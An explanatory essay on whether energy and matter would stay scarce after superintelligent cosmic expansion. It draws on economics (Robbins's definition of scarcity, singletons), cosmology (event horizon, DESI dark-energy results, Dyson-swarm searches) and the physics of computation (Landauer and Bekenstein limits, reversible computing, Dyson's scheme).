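# Would energy and matter stay scarce after superintelligent expansion, and would agents still compete for them?

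## What scarcity means and what the argument claims

In economics, a resource is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another purpose that someone values. Energy and matter are scarce today because, for example, electricity that runs an aluminium smelter cannot also heat homes. A civilization with superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, could run industry on the scale of whole planets and collect much of the Sun's light, and later that of other stars. Some people expect this abundance to end scarcity, and with it any reason for people or machines to compete over resources. Others answer that even a very large supply is finite, so some projects will always have to give way to others.

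Elon Musk told The Economist that AI and robotics would make goods and services so abundant by 2036 that money would become irrelevant (Fortune, 2026). He reasoned that people want money for what it buys, and that machines would produce more than anyone could consume. He had earlier said on the podcast People by WTF that he thought "money disappears as a concept" (Fortune, 2025). The Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics, makes the contrary case in an undated essay, *The End of Scarcity*. In its example, a civilization that captures the energy of its star still has only a finite amount per unit of time, so it must decide how much to give to interstellar travel, planetary engineering and vast simulations. Much of this dispute is over what "scarcity" means.

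### Two senses of scarcity

In everyday speech, scarcity means having too little of what people need, such as food, shelter or medicine. That kind of scarcity ends once production is high enough and the products reach everyone. Economists usually mean something wider, and their wording comes from the British economist Lionel Robbins. His *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020) notes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* that this is reputed to still be the most widely used definition of economics.

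Robbins worked the idea out from a man living alone who divides his day between earning and leisure. He wants more of both than he has, and he can spend each hour on either, so he has to choose. He would face no economic problem if he had enough time and means for everything he wanted, or if his means had no alternative use. Robbins remarks that the manna that fell from heaven may have been in short supply, but people could not economise on it because they could neither exchange it nor keep it for later. Energy is different from manna because the same joule can smelt iron or run a computer.

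These conditions don't include poverty or unlimited wants, although textbooks often add unlimited wants. Schmidt, in *The scarcity definition of economics revisited*, points out that later economists wrote of "scarce resources and unlimited human wants", a phrase missing from the 1932 definition. The argument requires only that one agent has a use for one more unit, which is much harder to refute than the claim that every agent has endless wants.

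A free good, the opposite of a scarce one, is so plentiful that everyone can take all they want without anyone else giving anything up. Robbins's example is air, since nobody sacrifices anything by losing a cubic foot of it. A good can have a price of zero and still be scarce, as a bakery's free samples are, because making them uses up flour and labour. Whether a good is free depends on how much is available compared with how much everyone wants, so air is scarce in a submarine. Robbins allowed that creatures might exist with ends so limited that every good would be free to them. This passing concession is the best starting point for the hopeful view. If everyone in the far future had such limited ends, energy could be a free good for them, as air is for us.

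A resource is rival if one agent's use of it makes it unavailable to others. Energy and matter are rival, but ideas are not, since any number of engineers can apply the same theorem at once. A rival resource can still be free. Nobody else can breathe the air in your lungs, but there is plenty left for everyone. Superintelligent machines might make designs, proofs and software almost free to share, but the energy that runs the software would still be rival.

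Post-scarcity is a condition in which everyone's material needs are met with little or no human labour. Resources can still be scarce in this condition. Suppose machines feed, house and treat every person using one per cent of the energy their civilization collects, and the rest goes to a giant telescope, simulations and building more collectors. No one is poor or has to work, but energy used for the telescope is unavailable for the simulations. If different groups own energy and trade it, it will have a price.

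Musk described such a society on People by WTF, according to the transcript on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page. He spoke of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people have no money and can have pretty much whatever they want. He then added, "Energy is the true currency," and said that no legislature can pass a law and suddenly have a lot of it. So even if his prediction about money came true, energy would still be scarce in the economist's sense.

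Scarcity can persist without prices because prices are only one way of dealing with it. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the general abilities of a human mind) predicts that money will persist unless one AI system does all the economic planning, largely because prices pass information between parties who trade. A single planner might do without prices, but it would still have to choose between uses for its resources. Robbins made the same point about the executive of a communist society, which would have to decide whether to apply productive power "to this or to that". He called exchange a "technical incident", subsidiary to the main fact of scarcity.

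### What expansion would involve

Superintelligent expansion would start with factories that build more factories, so that output keeps doubling until energy or material runs short. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe one route in *Eternity in six hours*. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers mines and a launcher that sends material into space. Automated plants turn the material into solar collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury and speed up the mining until the planet is gone. The result is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Some of that energy then launches self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. In the model, the part of the probe that does the copying weighs 30 grams, though the paper also considers an upper limit of 500 tons, from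 a cautious 1980 design. On arrival, the probes build new swarms and launch more probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats such exploration as a search limited only by the availability of resources, whether or not anyone could settle the places it reaches.

All of this is what Armstrong and Sandberg call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and future engineers might plausibly build. Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes decades of proposals as still hypothetical, and cites reviews that identify low computing power and immature AI as the main difficulty. The scenario includes superintelligence because it would presumably ease both problems.

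### The argument in steps

The case for lasting scarcity rests on three premises.

1. The usable energy and matter within reach at any given time are finite.
2. At least one agent could always put more of them to use.
3. They are rival, so what goes to one use is unavailable for another.

If all three hold, some valued use always goes unserved, and scarcity persists. The case for competition adds a premise.

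4. There is more than one decision-maker, and their ends differ.

The decision-makers then compete for the resources, by bidding, racing or fighting.

Step 1 includes the words "at any given time" because a civilization that kept growing forever might use an unlimited amount of energy over its whole history and still have to choose this year between a telescope and a simulation. Step 2 requires only one agent, which could be a person, a company, a machine or a growing population. An agent with an insatiable goal, one that every additional unit of resources advances, would be enough. So would many agents with modest wants that together exceeded the supply.

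The Mises Institute essay argues that every agent faces scarcity. Following the economist Ludwig von Mises, it holds that anyone who acts prefers some states of affairs to others and cannot bring about all of them at once. The agent must therefore rank them, and having to rank them is scarcity. This reasoning covers machines as well as people, and it seems right as far as it goes. But it shows only that something constrains every agent, and that could be time or the speed at which signals travel. For example, a machine with a thousand years of observations to make and far more power than its instruments can draw is short of time, and an extra joule is worth nothing to it. Steps 1 to 3 are about energy and matter in particular, and analyzing the word "action" cannot settle whether advanced agents would run short of them.

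Competition, in step 4, means that agents seek the same rival resource. They may bid for it, race to reach it first, or fight to take or destroy it. Two companies bidding for reactor time at an auction are competing, and so are two probes heading for the same asteroid, though no one is harmed in either case. Scarcity alone does not lead to war, because the form competition takes depends on further facts, such as whether the resource already has an owner and whether others respect that ownership.

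Scarcity does not lead to competition when there is only one decision-maker. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton would still face scarcity, as Robinson Crusoe does alone on his island, because it would have to divide its resources among its purposes. Even with one purpose, it would have to choose between using resources now and investing them to gather more. But it would have no rivals for them, and Bostrom lists avoiding a race to colonise space among a singleton's advantages.

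Agents could still compete within a singleton. On Bostrom's account, it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they could bid for energy under rules that forbid them to fight over it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could also form if all advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. This complicates the phrase "their ends differ", because sharing a value would remove the motive for competition only if the value were a shared outcome, such as a particular state of the world. Two agents who each want as much as possible for themselves have, in one sense, the same value, but they are natural rivals. Bostrom's opinion, based partly on the historical growth of states and international bodies, was that life from Earth would more likely than not end up under a singleton. That opinion is reason enough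 not to take step 4 for granted.

### An example with 100 units

Suppose a region yields 100 units of energy a year. Agent A wants 10 of them, agent B wants 20, and neither has any use for more. They take 30, and 70 go unused. The energy is rival, since B cannot use a unit that A has already used, but it is a free good. B would lose nothing if A took an eleventh unit, and neither agent would pay for a unit or hurry to reach one.

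Suppose a third agent, C, can use any quantity of energy. C takes the 70 idle units and wants the other 30 too. Using a unit for one purpose now means giving up another use that some agent wants. This includes the 30 units that A and B use, since C would otherwise use them. A and B may not notice any change. If they still receive 10 and 20 units, they have everything they want and live as comfortably as they did when energy was free.

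Units would stay scarce even if the supply grew to 100 million a year. A and B would still take 30, C would take the other 99,999,970, and C could still use one more. That extra unit may be worth very little to C if C carries out its best projects first and has only trivial ones left. The argument therefore shows that C would lose something by giving up a unit, but not that it would lose much or ever find 30 units worth competing for.

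Suppose, finally, that C has the same appetite but no money, ship, weapons or other means of claiming anything. The 70 units lie idle again, a unit has no price, and A and B behave exactly as they did before C appeared. Whether the energy is scarce now depends on whose wishes count. If C's count, the energy is scarce, because each unit that A and B keep could instead go to a use that C values. An economist who counted only wants backed by purchasing power would call the energy free. On either view there is no competition, because competing requires some means of obtaining the resource, whether by purchase, speed or force. An agent with C's appetite has a strong reason to acquire such means, and could use the idle units to do so if A and B allowed it access to them.

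### The evidence that bears on each step

Step 1, that the resources within reach are finite, is largely a question for astronomy, which can put limits on how much energy and matter any expansion could bring in. The physics of computation bears on steps 1 and 2 together, because it limits how much thinking a joule or a kilogram can support, and so how far better engineering could substitute for more resources. Economic models start from a fixed stock and derive what happens to prices and owners' incomes when everything else grows.

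Step 2, that some agent has a further use for the resource, is the least settled premise. Researchers can observe and test how people and other living things behave when a resource becomes plentiful or runs short. For minds that do not exist yet, they have only theories about what goals those minds might have and about populations that grow until resources limit them. Step 3 needs little evidence, since hardly anyone disputes that joules and kilograms are rival.

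Step 4 and the competition that follows from it depend on how many decision-makers there are and what they can do to one another. Models of expansion describe races for unowned resources, while models of bargaining and conflict describe when rivals trade, deter each other or go to war. Law and moral philosophy are relevant because rules of division determine who may claim what, though David Hume thought rules of justice would serve no purpose under complete abundance.

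## Astronomical evidence: how much energy and matter can be reached

Step 1 of the argument is that the usable energy and matter within reach at any given time are finite. Astronomers can estimate the amounts, which are far larger than what humanity uses now. But in the standard model of cosmology, they have a limit that better engineering cannot raise. That limit depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the universe expand faster and faster. Recent observations have raised doubts about whether dark energy will keep behaving as the standard model assumes.

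### From one planet to 20 billion galaxies

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked possible civilizations by whether they controlled the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), adds a higher level, the affectable universe, which is everything that a signal or probe leaving Earth now could ever reach.

| | Power (watts) | Matter (kilograms) |
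|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ extracted each year |
| Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ (sunlight arriving) | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 10⁴¹ in stars |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 3 × 10⁵², mostly dark matter |

The power figures in the last two rows are Ord's. The mass in the last row follows from his estimate that the affectable universe contains about 10⁵³ kg of combined mass and energy, 69 per cent of which is dark energy. He estimates humanity's power use at 12 trillion watts, but it is closer to 20 trillion if we count all the energy in the fuels people burn. A Dyson swarm that caught all the Sun's light would supply about 20 trillion times as much power as that higher figure. The Milky Way could supply 100 billion times as much as the swarm, and the affectable universe a billion times as much as the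 Milky Way.

Suitable matter could run short before energy does. The Sun holds nearly all the mass of the solar system, and most of the rest is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. The four rocky planets together have about twice the mass of Earth. On the largest scale, Ord notes that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter. Nobody has much idea how to use dark matter, and the plasma may be too thin to collect. Excluding both leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg of the 3 × 10⁵² kg in the table.

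However, the column of watts may understate the energy available, because it counts only starlight. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so a civilization that fed black holes could get more than 50 times as much energy from the same material. The supply would still be finite, and producing energy this way would use up matter that could otherwise be made into machines.

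### Why the reachable region has an edge

The standard model of cosmology is called ΛCDM. Λ (lambda) stands for dark energy with a constant density, and CDM stands for cold dark matter. As space expands, matter thins out but dark energy does not, so dark energy gradually comes to dominate the expansion. The expansion then approaches exponential growth, and Ord calculates that distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

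Cosmologists track this growth with the scale factor, a(t). It equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. (Our own Local Group of galaxies doesn't stretch, because gravity holds it together.) In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. To find how much progress it has made on a map of the galaxies as they stand today, divide that distance by a. Light that crosses a million light years when a is 2 has passed only as many galaxies as now lie along half a million. Distance on today's map is what cosmologists mean by comoving distance. Adding up the progress from now until the end of time gives the greatest comoving distance that light leaving now can cover:

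D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from t = now to t = ∞

D is finite even though the light travels for ever, because the distance the light adds in each period, measured on today's map, shrinks fast enough. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that distances already doubled every 12 billion years. Light would cover about 8.7 billion light years on today's map during the first doubling, 4.3 billion during the next, then 2.2 billion, and so on. Each distance is half the one before, so the total is about 17.3 billion light years.

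The true figure is slightly lower, because matter still makes the expansion proportionally faster now than it will be later. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years. A calculation in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013), which uses slightly different inputs, gives about 16.7 billion. This distance is the cosmic event horizon, and light sent from here today will never reach anything beyond it. We can see many galaxies beyond it, but only by light that left them long ago. According to Ord, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can now observe could ever be affected by anything we do.

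A horizon can exist even if dark energy is not exactly constant. Dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density is called w, and w is −1 if the density never changes. The physicist Xiao-Gang He proves in *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* that a currently accelerating universe has a horizon if the w of each of its ingredients stays fixed. If w were −2/3, the scale factor would eventually grow as the square of time, and the integral of 1/t² out to infinity is finite. In *The Expanding Universe*, the cosmologist Tamara Davis (2026) gives a stricter condition, that expansion must become at least exponential, but Xiao-Gang He's algebra shows that slower acceleration is enough. If the scale factor grew only in proportion to time, without accelerating, D would increase without limit, though extremely slowly.

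### What lies inside it, and what delay costs

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within the horizon. The count could rise if astronomers find many small, faint galaxies, but the average galaxy would then contain less matter and energy.

Each year of delay brings the horizon about one light year closer, measured in today's distances, and puts an average of about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one part in 5 billion of those now reachable. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, a billion years about 20 per cent and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the ships, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by even one part in 5 billion. Cosmic expansion alone therefore gives a civilization very little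 reason to hurry, so any race would be due to rivals.

These figures are for travel at the speed of light. A craft that always moves at a fixed fraction of that speed eventually covers the same fraction of the distance light would cover. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) also uses this relation. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or some 20 million galaxies. Even this assumes that they speed up again along the way, since the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes.

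Matter is also easier to reach than to bring together. Nothing that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the horizon, can ever come back. The contents of about 2 billion galaxies could therefore in principle be gathered in one place, minus whatever the transport would use up. In about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will have moved out of one another's reach. Anyone living in the Local Group will then have only its 55 or so galaxies, many of them merged. No outsider could take resources from such a group or add to them, so any competition from then on would be among its inhabitants.

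### Signs that dark energy is weakening

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant. The main evidence against that assumption comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light years apart, at the universe's present scale, than a little nearer or farther. Astronomers measure how large this separation looks at different distances to work out how the universe was expanding at different times.

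DESI's second data release, in 2025, includes measurements from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Researchers usually look for change in dark energy by fitting the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how it has shifted. If dark energy is constant, w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) combines DESI data with the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang) and one set of supernovae, and finds a best fit of about w₀ = −0.77 and wₐ = −0.78. A value of w above −1 today means that the density of dark energy is falling.

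How strong the evidence looks depends on which supernovae go into the mix. Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO*, collect the published figures:

| Data combined with DESI's second release | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| Microwave background only | 3.1σ |
| Microwave background and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ |
| Microwave background and Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ |
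| Microwave background and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ, cut to 3.2σ by a re-analysis |

If dark energy were constant, a 3σ result would turn up by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ before claiming a discovery. Some other teams have reported more than 5σ for particular analyses.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the evidence that dark energy is changing. The largest figure in the table, 4.2σ, came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernova sample. Several studies traced much of it to the nearby supernovae, whose brightness seems to be slightly out of line with that of the distant ones. Leaving out the nearby ones largely restores agreement with constant dark energy. The survey's team then recalibrated its catalogue, which lowered the figure to 3.2σ. Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues find that most of the evidence for changing dark energy within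 DESI's data comes from two samples of bright red galaxies. Gialamas and colleagues also point to work that explains the mismatch while keeping dark energy constant, for example by revising the estimate of when early starlight stripped electrons from the gas between galaxies.

The evidence for changing dark energy also depends heavily on the microwave background. Chaudhary, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets*, leave it out and rely on DESI, supernovae and expansion rates inferred from the ages of old galaxies. The preference for changing dark energy then falls below 2σ with the Pantheon+ supernovae, and lies between 2σ and 2.74σ with Union3 or the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae. They conclude that the data cannot yet rule out the standard model. Davis (2026) still treats constant dark energy as the standard model and describes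 the signs of change as hints, to be settled by large data sets due in the next few years. That assessment seems right. Constant dark energy is still the best single assumption, but the case for scarcity should not rest entirely on it.

### What each possible future would do to the horizon

If the hints are real, the effect on the reachable universe depends on how dark energy changes in the future, and all measurements so far are of the past. If dark energy weakens a little and then levels off, the expansion will keep accelerating and there will still be a horizon, though it may lie farther away than 16.5 billion light years.

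If dark energy fades until matter dominates the expansion again, the horizon disappears. With matter alone in a spatially flat universe, the scale factor grows as time to the power two-thirds. The integral for D then grows without limit, so a signal sent today would eventually reach any galaxy. He acknowledges that his proof doesn't cover this case, and cites models in which the acceleration is temporary.

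The expansion could also reverse. In one model that Gialamas and colleagues fit to the data, dark energy comes from a field whose energy can drop below zero. If it drops far enough to cancel the energy of everything else, expansion stops and the universe begins to contract. Within this model, they find a 93.8 per cent probability that the field's energy will turn negative, which may lead to collapse. That isn't the probability that our universe will collapse, because it assumes the model is right. They chose the model for its physical motivation and because the data seem to favour fields of its general type. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* explains that in a collapsing universe the integral for D stops at the final crunch instead of running to infinity. In ordinary models of collapse, D is finite. Light might get farther than 16.5 billion light years on today's map, particularly if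 the collapse were a long way off, but everyone would have limited time before the crunch.

Wang (2025), in *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI*, makes the more extreme claim that expansion will slow to a halt and galaxies will never become isolated. He reaches it by extrapolating the w₀ and wₐ formula into the far future. The formula is a convenient summary of past data, and there is little reason to trust it so far ahead. With the best-fit values from Gialamas and colleagues, w passes zero when distances are about twice today's and then rises forever. Wang admits that this would make sound travel through dark energy faster than light, which relativity forbids.

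The opposite possibility is that w stays below −1. Dark energy would then grow denser as space expanded, shrinking the horizon to nothing and tearing apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. A civilization would have less matter and energy within reach and less time to gather them. Davis considers this "Big Rip" unlikely, because the theories that produce it are unstable.

### A finite total, and a total that grows for ever

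If dark energy stays constant, a civilization could ever reach only about 20 billion galaxies, but if the event horizon disappears, it could reach any finite number given enough time. *Forecast for the Next Eon* describes a universe with infinitely many galaxies and no event horizon as a very optimistic prospect for the survival of intelligence.

Nothing travels faster than light, however, so a civilization that started expanding at a definite time will have reached only a finite region by any later date. At ordinary densities, that region contains a finite amount of matter and energy. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of dark energy, so Step 1, which concerns what is within reach at a given time, would hold even if DESI's hints were confirmed.

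The supply would also grow slowly. In the universe dominated by matter, the comoving distance that light has covered grows as the cube root of time, so the volume and the number of galaxies in it grow only in proportion to time. The supply would double only when the age of the expansion doubled, so an agent or population whose use doubled every thousand years would outrun it almost at once. Even in a universe that didn't expand, the reachable volume would grow only as the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth in use would eventually overtake it.

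Ord doubts that a universe without a horizon would provide endless resources in practice. Physicists widely suspect that most matter eventually decays, so ships arriving very late might find only stray particles, too thinly spread to be worth collecting. In a large enough universe, other civilizations would also be expanding. However rare they were, a civilization's region would eventually meet others on every side, leaving each with a finite share.

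Dark energy is a possible exception to the finite total. Its density stays the same as space expands, so the amount of it grows with the volume, and Ord points out that it would far exceed every other source if anyone could extract usable energy from it. Nobody knows a way to do this. Even if someone found one, the region from which a settlement could ever retrieve anything would never exceed about 17.3 billion light years in radius, so the amount of dark energy within it would be finite at any given time.

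### The search for other claimants

If other civilizations have already begun to expand, some of these resources are taken. Astronomers can look for such civilizations by their waste heat, because using energy does not destroy it. A Dyson swarm that absorbed a star's light would have to give off nearly all of that power as heat, which would be infrared light if the swarm ran at the temperatures of ordinary machinery.

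In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies observed by WISE, a NASA infrared satellite, as part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into infrared waste heat. Fifty galaxies gave off enough infrared for that share to be above 50 per cent, but dust warmed by young stars produces the same glow.

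Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars in the Milky Way for *Project Hephaistos* and in 2024 reported seven Dyson sphere candidates, all small red stars that emitted more infrared than expected. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that the extra infrared came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars, and that such galaxies were common enough to explain all seven candidates. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one of these sources, which appears to be a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

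These searches are evidence against civilizations that had already captured most of the starlight in a nearby galaxy when the light we now see left it. They are much weaker evidence against civilizations that capture less starlight. A civilization with swarms around one star in a hundred would hardly change its galaxy's infrared glow, and one that drew its power from black holes might not capture starlight.

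A fast-expanding civilization would also give little warning. Ord shows that one spreading towards us at half the speed of light would have covered half the distance before we could first see it, and one at 90 per cent of light speed would have covered nine-tenths. It could hide for longer by postponing any conspicuous engineering until its light could no longer get ahead of its ships. It wouldn't need to reach Earth to matter, since a civilization starting now as far as 33 billion light years away could affect places that we could also affect. An empty sky would also give us no evidence about rivals from Earth, where several groups could be claiming the same asteroids before anyone had left the solar system.

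## Physical theory: how much computation energy and matter allow

Astronomers can estimate how much energy and matter a civilization could reach, but not how much it could do with each joule or kilogram. An LED gives many times more light per joule than a candle, and superintelligent engineers might find similar improvements almost everywhere. If those improvements never ended, a finite supply of energy and matter could be effectively unlimited.

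Computation is the use of energy and matter whose limits physicists have studied most closely. It covers much of what an advanced civilization might want, since simulations, research and any minds that ran on computers would all depend on it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) go further in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* and treat the capacity to store and process information as useful for nearly every goal.

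### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one has a minimum cost in energy. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states. After erasure it holds 0 whichever it held before, so two possibilities have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder, or entropy, to fall, so the disorder that leaves the cell has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. The least heat that will do is the Landauer limit:

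E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the microwave background today, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at 300 K, and for about 110 times as many at 2.7 K.

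A Dyson swarm with the Sun's whole output could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 K. Running it colder would allow more erasures per joule, but the power a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere that radiated the Sun's output at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 K each joule could erase 100 times as many bits, but the sphere would need at least 100 million times the surface area. Building it would take more material, so past a certain point saving energy this way makes matter the scarcer of the two.

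### Limits on speed and storage

The Landauer limit concerns the energy a computer uses up, but the energy it contains also limits how fast it can run. According to the Margolus–Levitin limit, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This allows at most about 6 × 10³³ steps a second per joule, or 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram of matter counted at its full mass-energy. The computer keeps this energy and can reuse it for the next step, but other computers can't use it in the meantime.

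Storage has a limit too. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram in a sphere 10 centimetres in radius, that is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Roughly, this is because packing in more information takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the limit at about 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 10¹²² for the reachable universe.

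Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. Sandberg and Manheim note that magnetic storage uses about a million atoms per bit and that DNA can use 32. One bit per atom seems possible in principle, for example in a diamond that encodes data in two isotopes of carbon. At that density, all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way would store about 10⁶⁷ bits. Better engineering could therefore let a kilogram of material store about a million times as much data as magnetic storage does, without using anything smaller than an atom to store a bit.

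### What reversible computing saves

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do a lot without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible computer uses only steps that could run backwards, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then reverses its steps to return its memory to its original state. In principle, it needs to spend energy only on setting up the input and writing the answer.

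Computing might need almost no energy if not for two tasks that Sandberg and colleagues identify: creating blank memory and correcting errors. Creating blank memory takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit. So does correcting errors, because a correction erases the record of what went wrong. Heat and quantum tunnelling cause errors. Heavier and colder bits have fewer, but over some 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid, so any machine eventually needs repairs.

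Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that driving a computation forward at a finite speed also loses energy at each step, much as friction does, and that this loss halves if each step takes twice as long. But if errors occur at a steady rate over time, a slower machine makes more of them per step, so the total energy needed per step, including for error correction, is lowest at some particular speed.

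So reversible computing could reduce the energy used for computation by an enormous factor, but not to zero. It also requires more hardware. Intermediate results take up memory while the machine runs, and a civilization that slowed its computers tenfold would need ten times as many to finish the same work by the same date.

### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think for ever on a finite store of energy. He assumed a universe that expands for ever without accelerating, so that the sky cools toward absolute zero. He also assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than flesh and blood, which would allow minds to move into colder and colder bodies. Finally, he assumed that a copy of a mind at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed, and each thought would then use half as much energy.

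The simplest version of the scheme uses a geometric series. A society with a store of energy E spends half of it in its first period of activity, half of what remains in the second, and so on:

E/2 + E/4 + E/8 + … = E

The total energy used never exceeds E, however many periods there are. If the temperature halves each period along with the energy used, each thought takes half as much energy as in the period before, so every period allows the same number of thoughts. Because the periods never end, the total number of thoughts is unlimited.

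Waste heat limits how cold a continuously running mind can get. A mind at half the temperature has half as many thoughts per second and uses half as much energy on each, so its heat output falls with the square of the temperature. But the most heat that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson proposed that the society hibernate for a growing share of the time while its radiators keep working.

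In Dyson's calculation, the temperature falls smoothly, in proportion to time raised to the power −p. With hibernation, the total amount of thought grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the total energy used stays finite if p is greater than 1/3, so any value between the two meets both conditions. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever with about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

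Even then, energy would still be scarce for some societies. In Dyson's formula, the energy a society needs rises in proportion to its complexity, so a society twice as complex would need sixteen hours of sunlight rather than eight. A population of fixed size could live forever on very little energy, but a growing one would still be limited by its store.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

The physicists Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme fails. In a universe with constant dark energy, the cosmic event horizon gives off very faint radiation at a fixed temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues calculate as 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The sky never gets colder than that, so its temperature can halve only about 100 times from today's 2.7 K. After that, the minimum energy needed per thought stops falling, and a finite energy store can power only a finite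 number of thoughts. The horizon's radiation couldn't replenish the store, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more usable energy than the radiation then provides.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that no civilization can collect infinite energy, even if the expansion doesn't accelerate. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on dark energy being constant, which is in doubt. As matter thins out, a collector has to draw on an ever larger volume to gather the same amount. Krauss and Starkman let the collecting machines grow and multiply, ignore the energy needed to run them, and still get a finite total. Gravity could pull in matter from a distance, but in most expanding universes the expansion eventually stops any more from arriving. In a flat universe dominated by matter, ever larger structures might keep forming, but these would eventually collapse into black holes with the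 civilization inside.

Sandberg and Manheim are more hopeful. They think that without dark energy, settlers could keep acquiring matter until the matter decayed. The two papers seem to be about different kinds of civilization. Krauss and Starkman's calculation is most convincing for one that brings its fuel home, and less so for settlers who use fuel where they find it.

A more mundane problem with hibernation is that it requires an alarm clock to wake the sleepers. The clock uses energy, and one made from a finite amount of matter will eventually fail, with nobody awake to repair it.

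Krauss and Starkman reject reversible computing as a way for life to continue forever on finite energy. A civilization with finite matter has finite memory. If it keeps taking in new information, it must eventually erase old information, which dissipates energy. If it never erases anything, it can only repeat the same finite set of states. They allow that this might be some sort of existence, "even nirvana", but they don't count it as life.

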